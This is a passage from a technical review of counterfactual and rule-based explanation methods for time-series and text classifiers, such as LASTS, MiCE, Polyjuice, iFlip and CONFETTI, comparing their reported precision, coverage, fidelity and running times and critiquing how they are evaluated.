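Rules are most useful when the examples look alike. In the Libras dataset, each hand movement consists of two signals and belongs to one of 15 classes. Rocket labelled one movement a "face-up curve", and its nearest counterexemplars, all labelled "horizontal wavy", are almost impossible to tell apart from the exemplars by eye. The factual rule has four conditions. Three each require a subsequence to be present, and the fourth requires the subsequence s1026 to be absent from the first signal. The counterfactual rule differs only in requiring s1026 to be present. This difference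 helps the reader notice a slightly lower dip in the middle of that signal, which most people would have missed.

### How precise and how general the rules are

Spinnato and colleagues measured LASTS's rules on 15 datasets, using Rocket as the black box and explaining at most 50 series per dataset. Factual rules had an average precision between 0.91 and 1.00, depending on the dataset, and covered between 26% and 50% of the neighbourhood. Counterfactual rules had a precision between 0.78 and 0.99, but their coverage ranged from 1% to 43%.

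| Dataset (number of classes) | Factual precision | Factual coverage | Counterfactual precision | Counterfactual coverage | Anchor's precision | Anchor's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder-bell-funnel (3) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| ECG5000 (5) | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Coffee (2) | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Bone outlines (2) | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
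| Libras (15) | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

A fully precise rule can cover at most about half of the neighbourhood. LASTS balances the neighbourhood, so about 250 of 500 neighbours have the same label as x. A rule that covers exactly those 250 has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.5. To cover 300, a rule would have to include at least 50 neighbours with another label, so its precision could not exceed 250/300, or 0.83. The factual rules for ECG5000, with a coverage of 0.48, therefore cover nearly all the exemplars.

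LASTS measures the rule's precision and coverage on the same neighbourhood of generated series that it uses to fit the tree. A precision of 1.00 means that the rule makes no errors on these generated neighbours, which is a weaker claim than saying that it would hold for new heartbeats from patients.

The low counterfactual coverage probably results from choosing the path with the fewest changed conditions. For example, if 250 of 500 neighbours have other labels, and three tests on x's path divert 200, 45 and 5 of them in turn, then a path that differs from x's only in the last test covers 5 of the 500 neighbours. That is 1%, the same coverage as for Coffee. Counterfactual rules also had more conditions on average than factual ones on all 15 datasets, which suggests that they come from deep in the tree, where few neighbours remain.

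A counterfactual rule of this kind describes an unusual way of getting another label, and the reader doesn't see the path that describes the typical way. Someone who wants to know what distinguishes the other class in general would learn more from the counterexemplars.

The choice of SAX contributes to the problem. Spinnato and colleagues earlier compared shapelets with SAX words, using the same sampler and a neural network as the black box. On Coffee, ECG200 and GunPoint, the counterfactual rules covered 33% to 47% of the neighbours with shapelets and 2% to 11% with SAX. But the factual rules were less precise with shapelets (88% to 89%) than with SAX (at least 99%). A user who cares more about the counterfactual rule has some reason to prefer shapelets.

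### Comparing with Anchor and a global tree

Anchor, which searches for a precise rule without a tree, had a precision of 0.97 or more on the 14 datasets where it finished. LASTS matched it on five and was up to 0.09 lower on the others. Anchor's coverage was much lower, between 2% and 22%. The researchers treated each observation as a separate feature for Anchor, so its conditions limit the value at single time points. A heartbeat of the same shape that starts slightly later may not satisfy such a rule.

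In the paper's results, Anchor's rules were shorter than those of LASTS on seven of the 14 datasets, although the paper describes them as considerably longer. The difference stands out on Libras, where Anchor's rules averaged 11.7 conditions and those of LASTS averaged 4.6. The counts are also not directly comparable, because one condition about a subsequence can describe many observations at once.

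Spinnato and colleagues also fitted one global tree to SAX words from the original training data. Its factual rules were less precise than those of LASTS on every dataset, with precision from 0.58 to 0.98. Coverage is harder to compare. The global tree's coverage was 0.04 on a dataset with 25 classes and 0.33 on the cylinder-bell-funnel data, which has three classes. Both figures match the share of one class if all classes are equally common, so the researchers seem to have measured the tree's coverage on real data. A perfect rule there covers one class, whereas a perfect LASTS rule covers half of a balanced neighbourhood.

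The seven datasets with only two classes allow a fairer comparison, because one class is often close to half of their real data too. On these datasets, LASTS still covered more than Anchor, with 30% to 46% against 8% to 21%. The global tree covered more than LASTS on four of the seven. For Coffee, it did so with a single condition and a precision of 0.93, while LASTS used 3.6 conditions on average and had a precision of 1.00. A global tree may be enough when the classes differ in one obvious shape.

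### Running time

The 2023 version is faster than the first, partly because of its sampler and partly because of SAX. Spinnato and colleagues timed complete explanations on four datasets:

| Version | Cylinder-bell-funnel | Coffee | ECG200 | GunPoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search, shapelets (2020) | 116 s | 127 s | 120 s | 123 s |
| New sampler, shapelets | 65 s | 54 s | 54 s | 50 s |
| New sampler, SAX | 14 s | 52 s | 20 s | 20 s |

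Extracting subsequences takes most of the remaining time. SAX shortens this step from 60 seconds to 9 on the cylinder-bell-funnel data but hardly at all on Coffee, which has the longest series of the four datasets, at 286 observations. These times exclude training the autoencoder, which happens once per dataset.

Anchor took hours to explain one long series. The researchers could not finish testing it on a speech dataset with nine signals of 144 observations each, which gave Anchor 1,296 separate features. LASTS takes 20 seconds per explanation, so a cardiologist could use it on a few doubtful heartbeats, but explaining all 5,000 in ECG5000 would take more than a day on one machine.

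### ShapeX scores whole segments

Later work still explains a classifier through subsequences but changes what the explanation consists of. *ShapeX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses shapelets to decide where to divide a series, then scores each segment by its effect on b's output. This addresses a problem with earlier segment methods, whose arbitrary cuts may split one meaningful pattern or join two unrelated ones.

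ShapeX first learns a small set of shapelets from a training dataset. Its loss rewards shapelets that separate the classes, match real stretches of the series closely, and differ from each other. For a new series, it marks the time points where each shapelet matches strongly, and these become the segments.

ShapeX then computes a Shapley value for each segment, a measure from game theory that divides a team's result among its members. The value is the average change in b's output when the segment is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the segments. Suppose b's probability for "abnormal" is 0.1 with both segments A and B masked, 0.6 with only A visible, 0.2 with only B visible, and 0.9 with both visible. A adds 0.5 when it comes first and 0.7 when it comes second, so its value is 0.6. B adds 0.1 or 0.3, so its value is 0.2. The two values sum to 0.8, the total rise in probability.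 To save time, ShapeX considers only combinations of segments that are connected in time.

To mask a segment, ShapeX replaces it with a straight line between its two ends. This avoids the sudden jumps caused by filling the segment with zeros, but a heartbeat trace with a straight line in place of its main spike is still unrealistic.

Huang and colleagues tested the scores on electrocardiograms in which experts had marked the important regions. They used the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every marked point scores higher than every unmarked one. ShapeX reached 0.72 and the best competitor 0.66. Masking with zeros instead of straight lines lowered ShapeX's result only to 0.71, but removing the part of the loss that makes shapelets match real stretches lowered it to 0.24, so the quality of the shapelets evidently matters far more than the masking. On 112 datasets without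 marked regions, they masked the lowest-scored time points and checked how well the classifier still worked. ShapeX had the best average result.

The expert marks show where a cardiologist would look, but b may rely on other parts of the series. The shapelets may also differ from the patterns b uses, because their training loss uses the dataset's labels rather than b's. If b relies on an artefact that no shapelet matches, such as a flat stretch at the start of some recordings, ShapeX has no segment to attribute the prediction to. LASTS is better suited to finding such a mistake because it extracts its subsequences from series that b has labelled, provided that the autoencoder reproduces the artefact.

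Huang and colleagues also argue that ShapeX reveals causes instead of correlations. They prove that a segment's Shapley value equals the average effect of keeping rather than masking it. They make clear that this is an effect on the model's prediction, so it doesn't show what causes heart disease. In that sense the claim is sound, but it follows almost directly from the definition, and a similar claim holds for any method that alters inputs and queries b. The effect is also specific to the straight line, since replacing the segment with an abnormal beat might change the output by a different amount.

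One of their stated assumptions is that a segment's effect doesn't depend on which others are masked. Two of their synthetic datasets conflict with this assumption because the label depends on how many copies of a pattern the series contains. The average can still be computed, but it doesn't show that removing one copy may matter only when a certain number of others remain.

ShapeX produces neither rules nor counterexemplars, so it shows which stretch of a heartbeat raised the probability of "abnormal" but not what a normal stretch would look like. *TriShGAN* (2025) also uses shapelets, and it generates counterfactual series. For each class, it collects the shapelets that best separate that class from the rest, then finds the stretches of the input that match them, using the smallest sliding distance as in the shapelet transform. These stretches indicate which parts of the series matter most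 for its class.

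## Making contrastive examples without a surrogate tree

A program can also find a counterexample by editing x directly and querying b until the label changes. This requires no surrogate tree and often no autoencoder, so the comparison can start from x instead of its reconstruction η(z). However, these methods usually don't produce rules and often don't produce exemplars. Some also need access to more than b's labels.

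### Editing the words with the largest gradients

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) uses the classifier's gradients to choose which words to change. The gradient for a word measures how strongly the classifier's output responds to a small change in the word's vector.

The researchers first train an editor based on T5, a language model that fills gaps in text. They take a text, mask the 20% to 55% of words with the largest gradients, put the text's label in front and train the editor to restore the missing words. In this way the editor learns which words go with which label. To explain a text x, MiCE then proceeds as follows:

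1. Put the wanted label in front of x and mask the words with the largest gradients.
2. Fill the gaps in 15 different ways and query b for each result.
3. Mask fewer words if one of the results has the wanted label, and more if none has. A binary search tries four amounts between 0% and 55%.
4. If no result has the wanted label, start another round from the three most promising edits, up to three rounds in all.

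For an eleven-word sentence, the midpoint of the search is 27.5%, or three words. If that works, the program tries one or two words next.

With classifiers built on the language model RoBERTa, MiCE changed the label of practically all of 5,000 film reviews and altered 17% of the words on average. For newsgroup posts, it changed 99% of the labels and altered 26% of the words. Multiple-choice questions about a passage were harder, and it changed 92% of the labels and altered 33% of the words.

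The gradients and the training mainly make the edits smaller. Changing the label of a film review was easy even without this guidance. When the researchers masked random words, the success rate stayed at 100%, but the edits grew to 26% of the words. With an untrained editor, they grew to 36%.

When MiCE replaced only the closing "7/10" with "4/10" in a film review full of praise, the classifier's label changed from positive to negative. Ross and colleagues examined 902 reviews in which MiCE had changed at most 5% of the words. It removed ratings such as "8/10" and "10/10" far more often than their frequency would predict, so the classifier evidently relied on them in many reviews. Examples from xspells usually differ too much from the original to reveal this weakness.

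On 76 reviews that human editors had also rewritten, the editors changed 15% of the words and MiCE changed 18%, but MiCE changed only 30% of the words that the editors had changed. MiCE need not match the human edits, because it only has to change b's label, while the editors were trying to change what the review meant.

Ross and colleagues call the method model-agnostic, but it requires a neural network and access to its gradients, so it can't explain the random forests that Lampridis and colleagues used with xspells. It is also slow, at about 15 seconds per review, and three full rounds take 420 queries. An edit may contain unnecessary changes, because the program doesn't check whether part of it would have been enough.

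### Polyjuice writes variants before the classifier sees them

*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) generates variants of a sentence independently of the classifier. It uses GPT-2, an early language model, trained on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences, each marked with the kind of change that turns one into the other. Eight control codes name these kinds of change, including "negation", "quantifier", "insert" and "delete". A user enters a sentence and may add a code or mark where the change should go. Polyjuice generates the variants, b labels them, and a separate step selects which ones to show.

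Wu and colleagues change "It is great for kids" to "It is great for no one" and "It is scary for kids". In their illustration, a sentiment classifier still labels both variants positive, so they are exemplars. MiCE would discard them, but they reveal a mistake because the meaning has changed and the label hasn't.

To explain a decision, Wu and colleagues show variants of the text that contradict the word scores from SHAP, a method that estimates a Shapley value for each word. One classifier was 98% confident that two questions about helping a depressed friend were duplicates. The word "friend" had a low score, but replacing it with "woman" in one of the questions changed the label.

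Thirteen graduate students studied such scores, wrote about six variants of each example and saw how b labeled each variant. They then predicted b's labels for variants that Polyjuice had selected as surprising, and were wrong 45% of the time, which is close to guessing. Polyjuice's variants therefore contained information that the students lacked. The study did not test whether seeing these variants improved later predictions.

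Control codes also let researchers test one kind of change on many inputs. Wu and colleagues negated the second sentence in 895 pairs that a classifier had correctly labelled neutral, meaning that the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. Adding "not" changed the label to "contradiction" in about 43% of cases, while replacing a word such as "the" or "a" with "no" did so in 93%. This finding is nearly as useful as a rule and didn't require a surrogate tree.

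*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) questions whether Polyjuice explains b, since b only filters texts that another model has written. The labels still come from b, so each example correctly shows how b classifies a text. But Polyjuice doesn't steer its variants towards b's decision boundary, so a batch may contain no counterexample.

*TIGTEC* (2023) is only partly right that Polyjuice doesn't generalise because it has to learn from pairs of counterfactual texts, which many tasks lack. Wu and colleagues trained Polyjuice without data related to their test tasks, and crowd workers still judged that 76% of the variants for duplicate questions were probably written by native speakers. However, the researchers suspect that Polyjuice lacks the domain knowledge to find the critical changes in a specialised text.

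### Large language models as editors

Newer language models can rewrite a text without special training. A program gives the model the text, its current label and the desired label, and prompts it for a minimal edit. However, the language model has no information about b.

*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) has the language model revise failed attempts. After each rewrite, the program queries b and stops if b gives the wanted label. Otherwise, it returns the failed attempt to the language model with feedback, which may be b's probability for its label, a list of important words, or the language model's own criticism.

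The researchers explained BERT classifiers, which are smaller language models each trained for one task. The tasks were to label film reviews as positive or negative, sort news articles into four topics, and decide whether one sentence (the premise) implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). The table compares a single attempt by Llama 3.3 70B, prompted with a method called FIZLE, with iFlip and written criticism. Similarity measures how close the rewrite is in meaning to the original, and 1 means no difference.

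| Text edited | Labels changed, one attempt | Labels changed, iFlip | Similarity, one attempt | Similarity, iFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review | 92% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| News article | 42% | 90% | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Premise | 40% | 57% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Hypothesis | 53% | 68% | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Wang and colleagues report that, compared with three earlier methods, iFlip on average raised the success rate by 79% and lowered similarity by only 5%. For news articles, however, similarity fell by a quarter. To turn a sports story into a business story, the model has to replace much of its content, so the result gives little indication of which part of the original b relied on.

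Most of the improvement seems to come from retrying and checking, and little from the feedback. With the smaller model OLMo2-7B, a single attempt changed 40% of labels, averaged over the same four kinds of text. Repeated attempts without feedback changed 75%. Adding feedback raised this to 78% when it listed important words identified with SHAP, 80% when it listed random words, and 81% when it gave b's probability. Wang and colleagues observed that the models often rephrased whole sentences instead of using the word lists. Querying b for labels alone therefore gives most of the benefit.

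These rewrites read much better than the sentences that xspells decodes, and they usually stay on the subject of x. But the language model chooses changes based on what it has learned about the meaning of the wanted label. If asked to make a favourable review negative, it will probably replace the praise, which changes b's prediction, and never try changing only the rating. MiCE uses b's gradients, which pointed to the rating, so it found the weakness that changing the rating alone flips b's prediction.

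### Counterexamples to a model's own decisions

A language model can also be the classifier, and a user can ask it what change to the input would have changed its answer. The same model then both classifies and edits the input, so it might seem able to locate its own decision boundary.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested this on three small tasks. Seven models judged whether a person in the US of a given age and education earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each task used two to four features, described in sentences, and had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs. The researchers collected each model's label for every input, so they knew exactly where its decision boundary lay. This is impossible for film reviews because there are far too many possible texts.

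For each input x, the model first gave a label and then proposed a changed input x′ that should get the other label. The researchers submitted x′ in a new conversation, so that the earlier answer could not influence the result. Validity is the share of proposals that did get the other label. For the valid ones, they also measured how much larger the change was than necessary:

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

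Here x* is the nearest input to x that the model gives the other label, and d is Gower's distance, which scales the difference in each feature to between 0 and 1 and then averages over all features. If x* is 0.05 away from x and the proposal is 0.21 away, the excess is 0.16.

When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the models usually made much larger changes than necessary. The counterfactuals from OpenAI's o3 were all valid on all three tasks, but their average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked what would make a house cost more than $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. That house has five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet, so the answer is correct but gives almost no information about where the boundary lies.

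When told to make the smallest possible change and how it would be measured, the models made changes that were too small. The seven models' average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. For o3, validity was about 40% on all the tasks, but its valid proposals were now very close to the best ones, with an excess of 0.01 to 0.02. Averaged over all models and tasks, the models found a nearest counterexample in 15% of cases, up from 3%.

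Mayne and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. When they reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of the model's failed proposals failed under every wording, so an unstable boundary does not fully explain the failures. The models trained to reason step by step picked the nearest of four inputs at least 98% of the time, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle either.

Thirty reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B provided a better clue. The model compared distances correctly but never considered which label it would give the new input. Explicitly instructing it to do so raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

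All seven models date from April 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between general ability and success among the seven, but Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) did find one in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and sentence pairs, always asking for minimal changes. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, changed its own label for 17% of the reviews, and the largest, with 72 billion, for 94%. Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points on average.

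The two studies are compatible. Kalyvas and colleagues included models with only one billion parameters, while the smallest model in the other study had 27 billion. They also could not calculate the smallest edit that would have worked. A rewrite can keep most of a review and still go well past the decision boundary by turning every criticism into praise.

The prompt affects the size of the edit, as one example shows. A model labels the sentence "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" negative, edits it under two different instructions, and labels both edited versions positive.

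| Instruction | Counterexample | Words inserted, deleted or replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Make minimal changes | "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising" | 7 |
| List the words that caused the label, then change only those | "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience" | 3 |

The instruction to list words first resembles MiCE, except that the model lists the important words itself instead of having them identified from its gradients. It produced the closest edits in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, and its edits more often matched the words that human annotators had marked. But the edits didn't succeed more often, and for the largest Qwen model, the success rate on film reviews fell from 94% to 83%. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that such prompts can make an explanation look better without making it more faithful.

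Even the shorter edit doesn't show whether all three changes were necessary. Finding out would take six more queries, one for each way to make only one or two of the changes.

### Borrowing from real time series

For a time series x, the simplest counterexample is the nearest real series that b labels differently. That series is realistic, but it may differ from x at every point. Native Guide, the method in *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Delaney, Greene and Keane, 2020), copies only part of that series into x. It selects the part using a class activation map, which uses a neural network's weights to score how much each time point contributes to a label.

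Suppose b labels x normal and the nearest series with another label is abnormal:

| Time point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nearest abnormal series | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Native Guide's counterexample | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If points 2 and 3 have the highest combined score, Native Guide copies their values into x and queries b. If the label stays the same, it copies a longer stretch, and in the worst case the entire neighbour. In this example, b labels the result abnormal, so the search ends with two changed points, whereas the whole neighbour differs from x at all six.

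Delaney and colleagues compared Native Guide with the search by Wachter and colleagues, which minimises the distance to x directly. For a heartbeat from the ECG200 dataset, Wachter's search added erratic spikes at scattered points, which a cardiologist might take for a recording fault. Native Guide altered one continuous stretch, and the result looked like a heartbeat.

On the whole dataset, one outlier detector flagged 50% of the counterexamples from Wachter's search as unlike the real data, and 16% of those from Native Guide. But these figures depend heavily on the detector. On the synthetic cylinder-bell-funnel data, the same detector flagged half of Native Guide's counterexamples and another flagged none. The values Native Guide copies are real, but their combination with the rest of x is new, and the series may jump where the two meet.

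Native Guide needs a collection of real series and, in its standard form, access to the network's internals. SHAP scores can replace the class activation map when the network can only be queried. Compared with LASTS, Native Guide needs no autoencoder and leaves most of x unchanged, but it provides no rules or exemplars. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026) adds that methods of this kind favour common patterns and can miss rare but valid alternatives.

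Many series have several channels, such as the leads of an electrocardiogram. CoMTE, an early method for such data, replaces whole channels of x, one at a time, with the same channels from the nearest series with a different label. The explanation shows which channels are involved but not when the important difference occurred.

Paredes Cetina, Benguessoum and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification*, tested CoMTE against their own method, CONFETTI, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. CONFETTI begins much like Native Guide:

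1. Find the nearest real series that b gives another label with sufficient confidence.
2. Use a class activation map to find its most influential stretch, starting with a very short one, and copy all channels of that stretch into x.
3. Lengthen the stretch until b's probability for the new label reaches a threshold θ.
4. Run a genetic search that restores as many single values of x as possible while the probability stays above θ, and repeat it with shorter stretches.

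The genetic search selects for a high probability, few changed values and a short distance from x. Users can set how much weight the final choice gives to confidence and to changing few values. Without a class activation map, the program skips steps 2 and 3 and needs only b's probabilities and real series.

On seven datasets and two kinds of neural network, CoMTE changed the label in 91% to 93% of cases and left 54% to 57% of the values unchanged. CONFETTI changed every label and left 88% of the values unchanged when it gave full weight to changing few values. With equal weights and θ raised from 0.51 to 0.95, it still left 81% to 82% unchanged.

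Channel swapping can be coarse, as with the Libras hand movements. Each has only two channels, so swapping one leaves half of the values unchanged and swapping both leaves none. CoMTE left an average of 25% unchanged, so in at least half of the cases it must have swapped both channels and returned the neighbour itself.

CONFETTI has a perfect success rate because its search accepts only edits that reach the threshold. It is less certain that its counterexamples are realistic. The plausibility measure checks whether b gives the same label to a counterexample and the real series nearest to it, and all the methods scored 0.99, including one that had changed 99% of the values. The genetic search can also copy isolated values from single channels, which could produce spikes like those Delaney and colleagues criticised. The comparison excludes LASTS because LASTS also produces other kinds of explanation.

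### Following a gradient through latent space

LatentCF++ uses an autoencoder, as LASTS does, but replaces random sampling with gradient descent. It starts at z = ζ(x) and changes z step by step to reduce

loss(z) = (p(η(z)) − τ)²

where p is b's probability for the wanted label and τ is a target such as 0.5. At each step, the program calculates how b's output for the decoded series would respond to a small change in each latent feature, then moves z in the direction that lowers the loss.

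This can take far fewer queries than the tens of thousands that LASTS needs, but it requires gradients from b, so it doesn't work for a random forest. The loss doesn't include the distance from x, so the result stays close only because the search starts at z and stops once p reaches the target. As with LASTS, the whole series may change, and the search begins at the reconstruction.

In *Counterfactual Explanations via Latent Structure for Time Series Classification*, Yamaguchi, Kaji and colleagues (2026) address the lack of local control with a method called CELT. They train the latent space so that series with the desired label cluster together, away from other series. The training also makes it possible to edit one segment of time without changing the rest. To explain a series, CELT edits as few segments as possible, using the clusters as a guide.

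CELT doesn't need gradients from b. It also works with one-class models, which learn what normal data look like and flag whatever doesn't fit. For a flagged heartbeat, CELT could show a version that the model classifies as normal, with only one or two segments changed. However, somebody has to choose the desired label before training, whereas LASTS can use the same autoencoder for any label.

### The methods side by side

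The sizes in the table come from different datasets and measures, so they give only a rough idea of how much each method changes the input. The table includes xspells and LASTS for comparison.

| Method | What it needs from b | Material | Size of change | Readable rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xspells | labels | generated | often nearly every word | no |
| LASTS | labels | generated | can affect the whole series | yes |
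| MiCE | gradients and probabilities | generated words in x | 17% to 33% of words | no |
| Polyjuice | labels or probabilities, to select variants | generated | usually a word or phrase | no |
| iFlip | labels, and more for some kinds of feedback | generated | from a few words to most of the text | no |
| A model's counterexample to its own decision | labels, to check the proposal | generated | often too large or too small | no |
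| Native Guide | labels, plus internal weights or SHAP scores | part of a real series | one continuous stretch | no |
| CoMTE | probabilities | channels of a real series | 43% to 46% of values | no |
| CONFETTI | probabilities, and internal weights if available | values from a real series | 12% to 19% of values | no |
| LatentCF++ | gradients | generated | can affect the whole series | no |
| CELT | outputs, without gradients | generated | few segments | no |

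## How the explanations are tested, by measurement and with people

The published tests of xspells and LASTS use only calculated scores, with no human participants. Both papers list tests with people as future work. Researchers have tested related kinds of explanation on people, and the results were much less clear-cut than the calculated scores.

### Fidelity on training data and on the explained series

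For xspells, fidelity measures how often the tree agrees with b on the neighbours v in the latent space:

fidelity = (number of neighbours with tree(v) = b(η(v))) / (number of neighbours)

Lampridis and colleagues report average fidelities of 0.97 to 0.99 for xspells and 0.21 to 0.71 for LIME, and conclude that xspells imitates the black box much better.

The figures don't support that conclusion. The paper defines the score using the same vectors that the tree was fitted to. With at least 500 latent features to choose from, a decision tree can separate 200 vectors perfectly even if their labels are random. A tree grown with the default settings should score exactly 1.00, and the paper doesn't explain why the averages are slightly lower. The score is therefore almost no evidence of how the tree would label a new text near x.

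LIME's scores are strange for a different reason. Seven of its ten averages are below 0.5, although all five datasets have two labels and random guesses would match b's label about half the time. A surrogate that agreed with b on only 21% of inputs would agree on 79% if its answers were reversed, so the figures are probably not shares of matching labels. They may be R², the share of the variation in b's output that a regression accounts for, which LIME's software calculates for each explanation. Even if they do measure matching labels, LIME fits a linear model to texts with deleted words and xspells fits a tree to latent vectors, so the two scores describe different models on different inputs.

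Spinnato and colleagues instead test each LASTS tree on the series it is supposed to explain:

fidelity = (1/n) Σ I(treeₓ(η(z)) = b(x))

The sum runs over the n explained series, each with its own tree. The tree receives the reconstruction η(z), while the black box b receives the original x, so the score also falls if the autoencoder loses information that b relied on. With a neural network and a nearest-neighbour classifier as black boxes, the chosen version of LASTS scored 0.98 to 1.00 on four datasets, compared with 0.69 to 1.00 for single global trees. Each dataset had only 28 to 50 series to explain, so a score of 0.98 corresponds to one error.

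This test is fairer, but easy. Like LORE's "hit", it checks only one label per tree, so a surrogate that ignored its input and always returned b's label for x would score 1.00. The result rules out explanations that get x wrong, but it doesn't show that the tree agrees with b on other series near x. Showing that would require comparing the tree with b on new neighbours that weren't used to fit it, and neither paper reports such a comparison.

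### A nearest-neighbour classifier in place of a reader

Both papers use a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the most similar example it has stored, to estimate how useful the examples are. The examples count as useful if this classifier can recover b's label for x from a few exemplars and counterexemplars. Lampridis and colleagues say that the classifier "approximates a human".

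For xspells, the program picks n exemplars and n counterexemplars at random from the explanation and measures similarity by the words two texts share. The baseline is the same classifier with n random training texts per label. For LASTS, the program picks n exemplars, plus n counterexemplars for each of the other classes in the neighbourhood, and compares series by Euclidean distance. Its baseline uses n real series per class, drawn from the other series that the researchers explained.

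In both studies, the generated examples led to higher accuracy than the baseline, especially with few examples. Accuracy with LASTS was already high with one example per class and changed little up to 16, while accuracy with real series rose steeply as more were added.

The baselines are weak, however. A random spam comment and a random harmless comment may both have nothing in common with x, so which one is more similar to x is largely luck, whereas the generated examples come from a search around x. A more informative baseline would be the real text most similar to x with each label, which can also be found without an autoencoder.

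Ties may also be a problem for texts. With Optimus, reconstructions shared very few words with the originals, and the examples may often share none with x. All the distances are then equal, and the answer depends on how the program breaks ties. If it stored the exemplars first and returned the first of several equally distant examples, it would get b's label right every time, even though the exemplars were no closer to x than the counterexemplars. Lampridis and colleagues don't report how often ties occurred.

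A perfect score means only that x is closer to an exemplar than to any counterexemplar. A program could achieve that by returning x itself as the exemplar, which would teach a reader nothing. The measure also penalises good counterexemplars. Suppose b labels "the stupid brown fox" as hate, the exemplar is "a stupid red dog", and the counterexemplar is "the clever brown fox". The counterexemplar shares three of the original four words and the exemplar shares one, so the nearest-neighbour classifier wrongly predicts "neutral". Yet a reader would learn more from this pair than from almost any other, because the counterexemplar changes only the word that matters.

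The test therefore checks whether the examples lie suitably around x. To understand b, a person needs to work out which differences between the examples affect the label, which a classifier based on overall similarity does not do.

### Similar texts and similar explanations

Lampridis and colleagues also measured whether xspells gives similar explanations to similar texts. For each text x, they took the most similar text in the set, x_near, and the tenth most similar, x_far. Their coherence index is

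C = [dₑ(x, x_far) / d(x, x_far)] ÷ [dₑ(x, x_near) / d(x, x_near)]

Here d is the distance between two texts, based on their words, and dₑ is the distance between their explanations. For xspells, dₑ compares the most frequent words in the examples, and for LIME it compares the highest-scored words. Suppose the two texts are 0.8 and 0.9 away from x, and their explanations are 0.6 and 0.75 away from x's explanation. The index is then (0.75/0.9) ÷ (0.6/0.8), or about 1.11. A value of 1 means explanations change in proportion to the texts.

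Averages ranged from 1.09 to 1.33 for xspells and from 1.05 to 1.17 for LIME. The difference was statistically significant in most comparisons. Lampridis and colleagues expected LIME to do better because it can only choose words from the text, and similar texts contain many of the same words. They regard xspells's slightly worse result as a trade-off for more varied examples.

But the index can be near 1 even when the explanations aren't similar. If a program returned unrelated words for every text, every dₑ would be 1. With texts at distances of 0.90 and 0.95, the index would be 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, which is as close to the ideal as LIME's best average.

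The index also leaves out variation between runs on the same input, which is probably the kind that would trouble users most. Like LORE, xspells can give different results each time it runs. A moderator who runs it again and gets five new exemplars would want to know whether the conclusions also change.

### Testing the importance maps of LASTS

Spinnato and colleagues compared LASTS's saliency maps with maps from SHAP. They adapted SHAP to time series by dividing each series into segments and replacing a missing segment with a straight line.

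To measure stability, they calculated the average difference between each series' map and that of its nearest neighbour in the latent space. The difference was smaller for LASTS than for SHAP on 14 of 15 datasets, with averages ranging from 0.03 to 0.23 for LASTS and from 0.11 to 0.38 for SHAP. The choice of neighbour probably favours LASTS because it builds its maps from decoded latent vectors. Two series with similar vectors have similar reconstructions, so their maps will often be similar too, whether or not b treats the series alike.

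The deletion test replaces time points with the average of the series, starting with the most important, and queries b after each replacement. If the map is good, b's accuracy should drop quickly. The insertion test starts from an empty series and adds the most important points first, so a good map should make accuracy rise quickly. The score for both tests is b's average accuracy over all steps.

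Neither method was clearly better. On deletion, LASTS was better on six datasets and SHAP on seven. On insertion, each was better on seven. In the remaining comparisons, their scores were equal to two decimal places.

On some datasets the tests could hardly have separated a good map from a bad one. For the Coffee data, LASTS's deletion score averaged 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.50. Scores between 0 and 1 can vary that much only if nearly all of them are close to 0 or 1, so Rocket, the black box, must have been wrong almost from the first deletions for about half the series and almost never wrong for the rest. SHAP's results were similar. When a few altered points decide the outcome, the order of the others makes little difference. The altered series are also unrealistic, a problem that LASTS uses an autoencoder to avoid.

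Spinnato and colleagues also built six artificial classifiers for which they knew the correct explanation. They generated noisy series in two classes, each with its own pattern, and programmed every classifier to use only a particular part of the patterns. The correct map has a 1 at each time point the classifier uses and a 0 everywhere else. LASTS's maps had a lower median error than SHAP's for four of the six classifiers, and their errors varied less. SHAP tended to spread importance over more of the series.

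This is the most direct evidence that LASTS can find what a classifier relies on, because the other tests have no known answer to compare with. However, the error measure favours maps that highlight little. If a classifier checks a fifth of the series, a map that highlights a single point has an average error of only about 0.2. The researchers tested only the maps this way, though they could have used the same classifiers to check whether the rules mention the right pattern and whether the counterexemplars differ from x mainly in that part of the series.

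### Asking people to predict the black box

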